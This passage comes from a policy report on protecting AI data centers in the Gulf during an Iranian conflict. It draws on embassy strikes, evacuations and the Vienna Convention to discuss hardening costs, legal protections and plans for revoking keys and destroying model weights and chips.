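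A site that only runs AI models would lose less data than a cloud region, because the owner has another copy of the weights at home. But its hardware losses would cost more, because AI chips are much more expensive than ordinary servers.

### The US embassy in Riyadh

At about 1:30 a.m. on March 3, a drone got past the air defenses of Riyadh's Diplomatic Quarter and hit the US embassy. A minute later, another drone flew through the hole made by the first and exploded inside.

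The Saudi Defense Ministry reported a "limited fire" and "minor material damage", according to JNS's *Iranian drones hit US Embassy in Saudi Arabia*. But News' *CIA station among targets as suspected Iranian drones strike US embassy* (2026) describes an internal State Department alert, obtained by the Washington Post, that reported a partial roof collapse and structural damage.

The Wall Street Journal published a fuller account in April, summarized in UNN's *Iranian strike on US embassy in Riyadh hit CIA station*. The drones badly damaged three floors, including a secure area and the CIA's offices, and the fire burned for half a day. One source said that part of the embassy was beyond repair. Nobody died, largely because the attack came outside the daytime hours, when several hundred people worked in the damaged area.

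Open ground and thick outer walls protect an embassy from truck bombs, but a drone can fly over both. During the Iranian drone attack on the US embassy in Saudi Arabia, Marines and local guards could only help people take cover. The embassy had no air defense of its own and relied on the host country's, as Asia Today's *이란 드론 공격 받은 사우디 美 대사관, 공개된 것보다 훨씬 큰 피해* noted. Hours later, air defenses shot down several more drones, and debris fell near a kindergarten. Officials believed one of those drones was heading for a senior American diplomat's residence.

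The Revolutionary Guard's conflicting statements made the attack harder to attribute. The Guard at first described the explosion as part of its campaign against "American political centers" in the region, according to Ada Derana's *CIA station in Saudi Arabia damaged in Mondays suspected Iranian drone strike* (2026). Weeks later it denied carrying out the attack, according to Sözcü's *İşi aslı sonradan ortaya çıktı*.

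The embassy was still operating in November, when it issued security alerts and denied an online rumor of another drone strike. Diplomats can work from other rooms or from home while builders repair an office, but a server hall with a hole in its roof can't operate from another location.

The fire also points to a security problem that data center owners may overlook. A strike can open the most closely guarded room in a building and force its guards out, and then firefighters have to go in. Encrypted storage and an automatic power cut would then protect the model weights better than guards could. The owner should also plan to have someone stay near the damaged racks and count the drives once the fire is out.

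An owner may also struggle to document the damage. The Saudi Interior Ministry has warned that filming or sharing information about missile and drone impact sites can bring legal liability, according to Radio Generation's *US warns citizens in Saudi Arabia over Houthi attacks, airport disruptions* (2026). A company that needs photographs for its insurer should agree with the host beforehand on who may take them.

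### What the host owes when another country attacks

Article 22(2) requires the host to protect a mission against "any intrusion or damage", whoever causes it. Saudi Arabia therefore owed the US embassy protection from foreign drones as well as from Saudi rioters. Under Article 45, a host must respect and protect a mission's premises "even in case of armed conflict".

But the host promises only to try to protect the site. Iran had sent more than 2,800 drones and missiles at the UAE by September. Even if the defenders had stopped 99 percent, at least 28 would have got through. The United States has had the same trouble protecting its own troops. A US Army investigation found that an Iranian drone evaded US defenses and killed six American soldiers at an outpost in Kuwait, according to Arab News' *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses* (2026).

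"Appropriate steps" against air attack would probably include covering the diplomatic district with the city's air defenses, warning embassies when radar detects a threat, and sending firefighters quickly. A host might also have to let an embassy strengthen its roof or bring in equipment to detect drones. The US embassy in Baghdad has gone further by using a gun system that shoots down rockets, despite objections from Iraqi politicians.

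Saudi Arabia seems to have met this standard on March 3. Its air defenses around the Diplomatic Quarter stopped later drones that night. To show a violation, the United States would need evidence of a worse failure, such as a radar operator seeing the drones and not raising an alarm.

A shortage of interceptors makes it harder to judge whether a host has met its duty to protect an embassy. A government with ten air-defense batteries has to choose among airports, refineries, embassies and drinking-water plants. Article 22 does not require it to put embassies first, and a tribunal would be unlikely to blame it for protecting the water supply instead. The case for giving a data center priority would be even weaker.

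Article 22 binds only the host state, so the attacker owes the embassy nothing under it. Iran would instead be responsible for attacking Saudi territory and for any breach of the law of armed conflict. The United States paid China for bombing the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, but it had admitted a mistake. A government that denies the attack is unlikely to pay.

A company would have trouble recovering its losses from the host. Even under Bahrain's investment treaty with the United States, it would have to show that the host failed to take reasonable care, and hosting an American naval base would hardly count as such a failure. Many investment treaties also have a clause on war losses, but it usually entitles foreign investors only to the same treatment as local ones, so the company would get nothing if the host compensated nobody.

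### When a data center becomes a lawful target

Under the law of armed conflict, an attacker may aim only at military objectives. The usual definition comes from a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Iran never ratified the protocol, but most governments treat this rule as binding on everyone. An object is a military objective if, by its nature, location, purpose or use, it makes "an effective contribution to military action", and if destroying it would offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. Everything else is a civilian object. Even against a lawful target, the attacker must take precautions and must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage it expects.

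Embassies have no separate immunity under these rules. An embassy is normally protected as a civilian object, like an ordinary office block, but it can lose that protection if someone uses it for military action. Iran could argue that the CIA used its offices in Riyadh this way. Helping to choose bombing targets probably counts as military action, but only reporting on Saudi politics probably doesn't. Iran would still have had to weigh the likely harm to diplomats and other civilians in the building.

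Data centers are more exposed to this argument because one building can serve many customers. The Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked Amazon because the company supported the US military (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Iran's Mehr News Agency later made a more general claim in *سایه جنگ بر زیرساختهای هوش مصنوعی منطقه*, arguing that a data center loses the immunity of a civilian facility if its computing power serves military aims as well as the economy.

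Mehr is roughly right about the principle, since most lawyers accept that an attacker may target a dual-use object (one with both civilian and military uses). But the test applies to a particular building at a particular time, not to its owner. Amazon shares a Pentagon cloud contract with three other companies, but that does not show that its servers in Bahrain were doing anything for American forces. If they were storing targeting data for the US Navy, whose Fifth Fleet has its headquarters in Bahrain, Iran's case would be much stronger. Outsiders cannot tell whether they were, and Iran has not published any evidence that would settle it.

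The strikes also disrupted banking apps and company systems that had no part in the war. The legal significance of this disruption is unsettled because the rule on excessive harm covers deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects, and lawyers disagree about whether data is an "object". An attacker could therefore claim that it owed little consideration to people who lost only their records.

An AI company's overseas site could serve military users without anyone there deciding to. If the company's software sends each request to the nearest server with spare capacity, a US military planner's question could be processed in Abu Dhabi. The company can prevent this by setting the software to keep military customers' requests away from its overseas sites, and it can keep logs as proof. A government that wants military computing in the same country should put it in a separate building, well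 away from the commercial one.

These precautions will not stop an enemy that ignores the rules. In late March the Revolutionary Guard published a list of 18 companies it might attack, including American technology firms and G42, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). In October the speaker of Iran's parliament threatened governments and funds in the region that give land, money or energy to AI companies aiding Iran's enemies. American ownership does not make a building a military objective. Clear evidence of civilian use still helps the owner win diplomatic support and, perhaps years later, compensation.

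### How the Gulf projects have changed

The largest project under review is the five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, originally planned for a single site of 26 square kilometers (10 square miles). In September, people familiar with the project told Reuters that it would probably become a network of data centers across the UAE, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Officials were also considering putting some buildings underground, and the most sensitive ones, such as those holding military data, inside mountains in the north and northeast. The new design includes interceptors and electronic jamming, and probably blast-resistant concrete and more backup power and cooling.

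All of this came from anonymous sources, and G42 said work was progressing as planned. Reuters could not find out how close the UAE was to a final plan or what the changes would cost.

The first phase, Stargate UAE, is to stay where it is, with some added protection. It is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked. This puts the cluster close to where missiles are landing, though being near a base does not by itself make it a lawful target. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video with a map that they claimed showed the site's location, which was not then public. Two people later confirmed to Reuters that the site was near the base.

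Secrecy is therefore a weak defense for a large site. Oracle is still trying it. One of its executives said in October that the company was reluctant to say where all its new Gulf data centers were, according to The National's *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (2026). Secrecy may help a small data hall in an ordinary office park, but the host's air-defense command still needs the address to protect the building.

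Spreading the campus out would also require more guards. If the UAE divided five gigawatts among ten sites and every site ran an American company's best model, each would need its own guarded hall, or 300 people in total at the 30 Americans per hall in the earlier staffing example. The owner could avoid most of this by running the best model at two of the sites and smaller models at the rest. Dispersal also suits inference better than training, because a large training run needs its chips to exchange data constantly over very fast links.

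Companies have responded differently. OpenAI had planned to take 20 percent of the campus but had not signed a lease by September, according to people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI told Reuters it was making "good progress" in the UAE. The same month, Microsoft announced plans to invest more than $10 billion in the Gulf by 2030. An independent consultant told EnterpriseAM that several developers' boards had grown more cautious about new commitments.

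The State Department has adapted mainly by moving people. On October 21 it ordered non-emergency embassy staff and their families to leave Saudi Arabia because of attacks by the Houthis, an Iranian-backed armed group in Yemen, according to Gulf News' *US orders embassy staff to leave Saudi Arabia as deadly attacks escalate*. The Houthis' attacks that month included a deadly strike on Riyadh's airport. Washington had given similar orders in the Gulf before the war began and again in July. An embassy can cut the number of people at risk within days, but most of a data center's value is in its chips, which would take months to move.

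### What protection costs

| Measure | What it helps against | Main weakness | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Drones that steer by satellite or radio | Can disrupt nearby aircraft and phones, and does little against ballistic missiles | Low |
| Nets | Small drones | Heavier weapons break through | Low |
| Spare parts and backup power | Long outages | Does not prevent damage | Moderate |
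| Interceptors | Drones and many missiles | Defenders can run out of them, and debris still falls | High, and it continues |
| Underground halls | Drones and many missiles | Cooling and power equipment may stay exposed on the surface | About twice the cost of an ordinary building |
| Dispersal | Losing everything at once | More sites to guard and more copies of the weights | Depends on the sites |

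Only underground construction has a price estimate. Larry Hall, who owns a bunker business in Kansas, told Jones that an underground, nuclear-hardened data center costs more than $2,000 per square foot in the United States, about twice the price above ground. A shelter the size of an average data center might cost $200 million before cooling, energy and servers. Hall thought construction would take more than three years, compared with one and a half to three for an ordinary building. He has a commercial interest in bunkers, and building in the Gulf could cost more than in the United States.

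These sums are fairly small relative to the total cost of an AI data center. The Wall Street Journal put that cost at $50 billion or more per gigawatt, including servers, so a 200-megawatt site would cost about $10 billion. If the site needed between 500,000 and one million square feet, building it underground would add roughly $500 million to $1 billion, or 5 to 10 percent. The mixed guard force in the earlier example costs $12.6 million a year, so $500 million would pay for it for about 40 years.

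Burying the site would pay for itself if it removed a 5 to 10 percent risk of losing everything over the site's life, or about 1 to 2 percent a year over five years. The risk in the Gulf has probably been higher than that in 2026, but this is true of few other regions. The calculation leaves out the cost of opening later and assumes that an underground site is safe, which it would not be if a drone could disable it by hitting the cooling towers.

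Interceptors can cost far more than the drones they target. An Iranian Shahed drone is thought to cost tens of thousands of dollars, while the newest Patriot missile costs about $4 million. Cheaper interceptors exist, but an attacker can still try to exhaust the defenders' stock. Successful interceptions can also kill people. On October 21, defenders hit a drone aimed at a Saudi oil field, and the falling debris killed two workers.

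### Who should pay for air defense

Jesse Marks, whose argument Jones describes, wants host governments to protect data centers as they do refineries and desalination plants. He sees no reason a data center should be more vulnerable to ballistic missiles than an oil refinery. Gulf states already have the radars, interceptors and legal power to shoot down drones and missiles, which companies lack. They also invited the data centers. But government defense of refineries does not always succeed. A drone started a fire at Saudi Arabia's Ras Tanura refinery on March 2, according to NewsX's *US Embassy In Riyadh Attacked, Hit By Iranian Drones* (2026).

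Companies could pay for part of the protection. They can install nets, strengthen roofs and store spare parts without military help, though jamming would need the host country's permission. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, told EnterpriseAM that the many ways to harden a data center are expensive and make building in the Gulf less attractive. He already opposed building there before the war, so he may be quicker than others to see the costs as prohibitive. Insurance has also become much more expensive, and companies will pass some of these costs on to customers.

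The US government could station its own air defenses near the sites. This would reassure companies, but American taxpayers would pay to protect private investments abroad, and the United States would take on the kind of new military commitment that Brookings warned about. An air-defense battery is also a military objective, whoever owns it, so it should be some distance from the servers.

A workable split would have the host pay for radars, interceptors and warnings, and the company pay for the building and for backup capacity outside the region. Washington would pay only where its own agencies need the site. The contract should specify which air-defense unit covers the site and how the company receives warnings, because a general promise of protection leaves the host free to move its missiles elsewhere. In July, Washington announced rules that let G42 and US companies in the UAE obtain advanced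 chips without a license, so it would now have to add these terms to those rules instead of making them a condition of each license.

Even a host that pays in full can offer only limited protection. The Saudi embassy in Washington said that the kingdom's air defenses had intercepted 209 Houthi threats between September 24 and November 24, according to JNS's *Rubio condemns Houthi attacks on Saudi Arabia*. On November 24, a drone attack on Riyadh's financial district wounded 11 people. The attack reportedly hit the headquarters of the sovereign wealth fund that owns Humain, the second hit on the building in less than a week.

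## Preparing to abandon the site

The walls and vault doors that shelter embassy staff until the police arrive also give them time to destroy sensitive material and escape if nobody comes. When the US embassy in Tehran was seized in 1979, the staff had about three hours.

The owner of an AI site should know beforehand what its staff could destroy or remove in the time they are likely to have.

### How an embassy plans to leave

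Each US post has an Emergency Action Committee, a group of senior staff who advise the chief of mission in a crisis. The committee writes an emergency action plan and must update it every year. GAO's *Embassy Evacuations* (2017) describes the process.

The plan lists decision points, events that require the committee to meet and consider a response. If the danger grows, the chief of mission can ask the Under Secretary for Management in Washington to approve an authorized departure, which lets families and some staff leave if they wish. An ordered departure requires them to leave. Each approval lasts 30 days, and Washington can renew it for up to 180 days. If the post becomes too dangerous for anyone, the department suspends operations and everyone leaves. These steps can happen quickly. During one crisis in Pakistan, Washington approved an authorized departure almost as soon as the ambassador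 recommended it and soon changed it to an ordered one, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2003).

A post that suspends operations must decide which sensitive material to ship out and which to destroy. Only Americans with clearances may destroy it, by approved methods such as shredding, burning or degaussing (erasing magnetic storage with a strong magnet). They can begin destroying it long before anyone leaves. In 2012 the embassy in Beirut started destroying classified papers as a precaution during protests, according to The Times of Israel's *Diplomats at US Embassy in Beirut destroying classified documents*.

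Embassy staff usually leave on ordinary flights, but the US military can evacuate them if necessary. Under the State Department's "no double standard" policy, an embassy must share relevant threat information with private Americans in the country as well as with its own staff. An AI company's American employees would benefit from this policy, but it doesn't guarantee them a place on an evacuation flight.

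Diplomatic posts have often skipped required emergency drills. They must run nine types of drill each year, or twice a year if the threat from terrorism or political violence is high. Between fiscal years 2013 and 2016, posts reported completing 52 percent of the required drills, and the most threatened posts only 44 percent. GAO also examined 20 emergency plans, which ran from 913 to 1,356 pages, and officials at all six posts it contacted said such plans were hard to use in an emergency. A data center's plan should put the instructions for the first hour on one page.

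### Tehran: shredding that failed

As militants broke into the Tehran embassy, its staff shredded secret papers, but some of the shredders cut the pages into long strips. Iranians later pieced many of the strips together, reportedly with help from carpet weavers. They published the reconstructed papers, along with others the staff had not shredded, in dozens of volumes called *Documents from the U.S. Espionage Den*.

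The papers exposed Iranians who had dealt with the embassy. Abbas Amir-Entezam, who had been deputy prime minister, spent years in prison after a court used the papers as evidence that he was a spy. His case is a reason to treat customer records at an AI site as seriously as model weights, since a record can endanger the person it names.

Encrypted weights are safer to leave behind than shredded paper. A patient person can reassemble the strips, but an encrypted file is useless without its key, provided that nobody copied the key earlier and no readable copy of the weights remains on another drive.

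### Sana'a, Kabul and Khartoum

The US embassy in Sana'a had months of warning. Houthi rebels took control of Yemen's capital in September 2014 and seized the presidential palace the following January. On February 11, 2015, the embassy closed and its remaining American staff flew out on a civilian plane. The Marines had to give up their weapons to board, so they destroyed the heavier ones at the embassy and smashed the rest with sledgehammers at the airport. The staff left in an orderly way, but the rebels still took the embassy's vehicles.

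The embassy in Kabul also had months to prepare, but its staff had only two days for the final evacuation. President Biden announced the American withdrawal on April 14, 2021, and on April 27 the State Department ordered some staff to leave. The order to evacuate everyone came on August 14, the Taliban entered the city the next day, and the compound was empty by the morning of August 16.

The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Disposition of Sensitive Security Assets at U.S. Embassies* (2024) found that the embassy left behind 26 percent of its firearms and 63 percent of its armored vehicles. Staff tried to disable about a tenth of the abandoned vehicles by methods such as pouring sand into the fuel tanks, but they weren't sure it worked.

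The embassy finished its destruction plan on August 10, with question marks still in place of time estimates. The plan assumed that the embassy would already have shipped out much of its equipment, which had not happened. Staff planned to burn the vehicles, although US military officials had warned as early as January that smoke could interfere with the evacuation. Staff then arranged to crush the vehicles with a rented excavator, but it arrived too late. Quick-setting concrete to bury the guns was not ordered until July 25, and it did not arrive in time either.

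Reluctance to prepare made this worse. Embassy leaders feared that visible preparations would cause panic and weaken the Afghan government, and staff hoped to save the equipment. On August 13, workers at a training center were ready to destroy its armored vehicles, but the next day embassy security staff told them to wait and prepare the vehicles for shipment. The Taliban arrived before the vehicles were shipped, and the vehicles stayed there intact. The department still had to pay the shipping firm more than $145,000.

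The Bureau of Diplomatic Security objected that the auditors gave too little weight to the difficulty of evacuating one of the world's largest embassies. The objection is fair, but the embassy's planners had known about some of these weaknesses for years. The Washington Times (2013) reported that an inspection had found the embassy had no complete inventory of the papers, data and equipment it would need to destroy.

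The embassy in Kyiv removed all its guns and armored vehicles before Russia invaded in February 2022, though its security staff said they had never written a destruction plan. They had less to move than the embassy in Kabul, and about three weeks between the first departures and the embassy's relocation to Lviv. One senior official admitted that they might have had to abandon equipment too if the evacuation had been faster. A small inventory and an early start seem to have helped Kyiv more than a written plan helped Kabul.

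In Khartoum, fighting broke out on April 15, 2023, and the embassy closed a week later. Some staff couldn't reach the compound, which the drills had not allowed for. The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Department's 2023 Evacuation of Embassy Khartoum* (2025) found that staff destroyed the classified papers within hours because they had practiced it. Other sensitive papers, such as personnel records and visa applications, took several days to destroy. Shredders broke down after two or three days of constant use, so staff burned paper in pits. When someone hit a piece of equipment with a sledgehammer, its lithium-ion battery ruptured and filled the room with smoke. Smashing servers could create a similar hazard, because many data centers contain large lithium-ion batteries.

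Neither the embassy's second-ranking diplomat nor its regional security officer had read the department's review of the Kabul evacuation, which had recommended that dangerous posts keep less sensitive material. One official said people in the department could read it only by checking out a paper copy. The security officer later went through evacuation reports dating back to 1991 and repeatedly found the same lessons.

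### What the host owes after the staff leave

Article 45 of the *1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* applies when two countries break off relations or when one recalls its mission, even temporarily. The host must "respect and protect" the mission's premises, property and archives, even in a war. The sending state may put them in the custody of a third country acceptable to the host.

Other articles protect the people. Under Article 39, diplomats normally keep their immunity until they leave or have had a reasonable time to do so. Article 44 requires the host to help them leave, if necessary by providing transport for them and their property. But Article 44 doesn't cover the host's own citizens, who can be the most exposed. In 2021 the Houthis entered the closed US embassy compound in Sana'a and detained Yemenis who had worked for the embassy.

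Article 45 protects an empty embassy less than Article 22 protects a working one, because it does not make the building inviolable. After the Libyan mission's staff left London in 1984, British police searched the building with a Saudi diplomat present. Article 24 gives the archives more protection by making them inviolable "at any time".

The United States has regained some of its closed embassies but not others. Switzerland took charge of the embassy in Havana after the United States broke off relations with Cuba in 1961. American diplomats returned to the building in 1977 and reopened it as an embassy in 2015. Switzerland has represented American interests in Iran since 1980, but Iran kept the embassy compound and opened part of it as a museum. In Kabul, Afghan employees looked after the embassy after it closed in 1989. A crowd set fire to it in September 2001, a few months before the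 Americans came back. The Americans left again in 2021, and Qatar now represents the United States there, but the Taliban control the city. Satellite images show that someone took equipment from the compound after the evacuation.

A third country's custody of an embassy seems to work when the host government also wants to keep the building available for the diplomats' return. Custody gives the third country legal grounds to object to a break-in, but no force to stop one.

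No rule like Article 45 protects a company's empty data center. A landlord can claim unpaid rent, a tax office can seize the servers, and a court can appoint someone to run the company's local business. Even a data-embassy arrangement protects the site only while the arrangement is in force, and the Saudi draft's limit of 120 days is far shorter than Estonia's two years. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the draft would let the Council of Ministers end an agreement on national security grounds.

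A company could ask the host to accept a contractual version of Article 45. The host would guard the closed site for a year, a security firm from an agreed third country would hold the keys to the building, and the company could remove its equipment without new permits. A host that expects relations to stay good would give up little by agreeing.

### How long an AI site would need

The hypothetical 200-megawatt site from the staffing example can show what the owner could save in an emergency. It has 100,000 chips in four halls, with the most capable model in one of them. All the following figures are assumptions:

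- Each server holds eight chips and four storage drives, so the hall with the best model has 3,125 servers and 12,500 drives.
- Each drive stores 15 terabytes and can overwrite itself at three gigabytes per second, which takes about 83 minutes. All the drives can do this at once.
- One percent of the drives, or 125, don't confirm that they have finished. A team needs ten minutes to find, remove and shred each one, so three teams need about seven hours.
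- One person can ruin the chips in a server in ten minutes. Ten people working without a break would need 52 hours to finish that hall.
- A crew needs two hours to drain the cooling system, disconnect a server and pack it. With 20 crews working 20 hours a day, removing all 12,500 servers would take about 63 days.

Revoking the encryption keys takes seconds once someone in the United States gives the order. Staff then have to cut the power or restart the servers to clear the readable weights from memory. The table allows 15 minutes for both steps.

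| Task | Time needed | 3 hours (Tehran, after the break-in) | 48 hours (Kabul, after the order) | 7 days (Khartoum) | 4 months (Kabul and Sana'a, from the first clear warning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke keys and clear memory | 15 minutes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Overwrite the drives in the best model's hall | 1.5 hours | Yes, if staff start at once | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shred the drives that failed to overwrite | 7 hours | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
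| Ruin the chips in that hall | 52 hours | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Remove all the chips | 63 days | No | No | No | Yes, if the host lets them leave |

These tasks can conflict, because overwriting the drives needs electricity but cutting the power is the quickest way to clear the memory. If intruders are already inside, staff should cut the power and leave the encrypted drives. With more time, they can restart the servers without loading the model and then overwrite the drives. Overwriting is still worthwhile after revoking the keys, because an engineer may have left a readable test copy on a drive, or a thief may have copied a key months earlier.

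A missile can arrive with no usable warning at all, and then only expiring keys and automatic power cuts would help.

A company would probably leave its chips behind, partly for lack of time and partly because of what they cost. The State Department spent about $25.5 million on 53 evacuations between 2010 and 2016, less than $500,000 each, so leaving early and coming back was cheap. But the chips in one hall, at $40,000 each, would cost $1 billion. Embassy staff in Kabul hesitated to destroy a few armored vehicles, and a company would hesitate far longer to destroy $1 billion of hardware. A partner or lender might also own the chips and sue if they were destroyed.

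The company should therefore assume that whoever takes the building will get working chips, though perhaps without repairs or software updates. Researchers have proposed chips that stop working unless their owner regularly renews a digital license, which would let someone in the United States disable them remotely. If such chips become common, they would be more useful to an overseas site than any destruction plan.

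Removing the chips would take about half of the 120 days in the Saudi draft, not counting customs checks or shipping. It would also require the cooperation of a government that had just ended the agreement.

### Who may give the order

At an embassy, the chief of mission asks Washington to approve a departure, and the regional security officer is mainly responsible for disposing of armored vehicles. Despite these assigned roles, staff in Kabul gave investigators different accounts of when leaders had decided to evacuate, and some learned of it from the loudspeakers.

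An AI company could require more authority for actions that are harder to undo. Suspending a key is easy to reverse, so the shift supervisor at the site and the person on call in the United States should each be able to do it alone. If they are wrong, customers lose service for some hours. The company should not punish an honest mistake, because a supervisor who fears for his job will wait until he is certain. Permanently deleting keys or destroying hardware should require two people in the United States who work in different departments. Some key systems already delay deletion. Amazon's, for example, lets a customer disable a key at once but waits at least seven days before deleting it.

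Nobody at the site should be able to restore a suspended key. If the host country knows this, its soldiers gain nothing by threatening the manager to restore it. They could still force the manager to phone headquarters and say that everything is fine, so headquarters should ask the US embassy what is happening before it restores service.

Someone could also fake a shutdown order. A criminal might threaten to take every site offline unless the company paid, or a rival state might take them all offline during a crisis. The system should therefore accept an order for only one site at a time, and staff should confirm the order by calling a number they already have before destroying anything.

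Local employees should take as little part as possible in the destruction. They have no immunity, and a prosecutor could charge them with damaging property or hiding evidence. The company can avoid much of this risk by revoking keys remotely, from the United States. Its agreement with the host should also allow it to remove its weights at any time, including during a dispute or investigation.

A company can destroy data calmly only if it has another copy. At the embassy in Khartoum, staff destroyed 49 American passports and 190 belonging to Sudanese and other foreigners, leaving their owners without travel documents during a war. A senior official said this caused "a lot more trouble than it was worth". The State Department has since told consular sections to try to return passports to their owners or take them out of the country. Model weights are easy to copy, so the equivalent problem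 at an AI site is customer data. The company should keep a backup in another country, if the law allows it, and return or delete old records before a crisis.

Customers also need the service to continue. Jesse Marks, a consultant, proposed that contracts let critical AI systems move to allied countries within minutes, as Semafor's *Gulf AI infrastructure faces its first stress test* (2026) reported. A company can copy the software that quickly, but it needs free chips in the new country. Keeping 25,000 chips idle would tie up another $1 billion. It would be cheaper to run less urgent work on the backup chips, such as research that can stop for a week, and interrupt it when a site goes down.

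### When the host applies pressure slowly

A host can also make a site unworkable without entering it. The number of people at US missions in Russia fell from about 1,200 in early 2017 to about 120 by late 2021, after the staff cap, rounds of expulsions and a ban on hiring Russians. Russia closed the US consulate in St. Petersburg in 2018, and the United States later stopped operating the other two. None of these steps closed the embassy in Moscow, but it could do less each year.

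Companies have lost property in a similar way. In September 2006, Russian officials withdrew an environmental approval for Sakhalin-2, a large oil and gas project led by Shell. That December, Shell and its Japanese partners agreed to sell a majority stake to the state company Gazprom for $7.45 billion. The complaints may have had some merit, which makes this kind of pressure hard to challenge.

A company facing this pressure may never see an event dramatic enough to trigger its emergency plan, so it needs thresholds based on small changes. OSAC, the State Department's security partnership with American organizations abroad, encourages those organizations to set their own tripwires and says a reduction in embassy staff should not be the first.

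An AI company can use visa renewals to decide when to move its best model out of a foreign site. In the staffing example, 30 Americans fill the six positions that protect that model. If the host renews only 25 visas, one position goes empty, so the company should move the model out before the old visas expire. It can arrange for visas and permits to expire in different months, so that a hostile ministry can't refuse to renew them all at once. It can also set limits for power cuts and permit delays, and decide what it will remove when the host exceeds each limit.

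Some preparations have to go into the original contract. The host could agree to buy the building and power equipment at a price that falls each year, so that leaving costs the company less than staying under pressure. Selling the chips to the host as well would need US permission. The company should also keep enough spare parts and fuel to run the site for several weeks without the host's help, so that it has time to erase its data properly and negotiate its departure.
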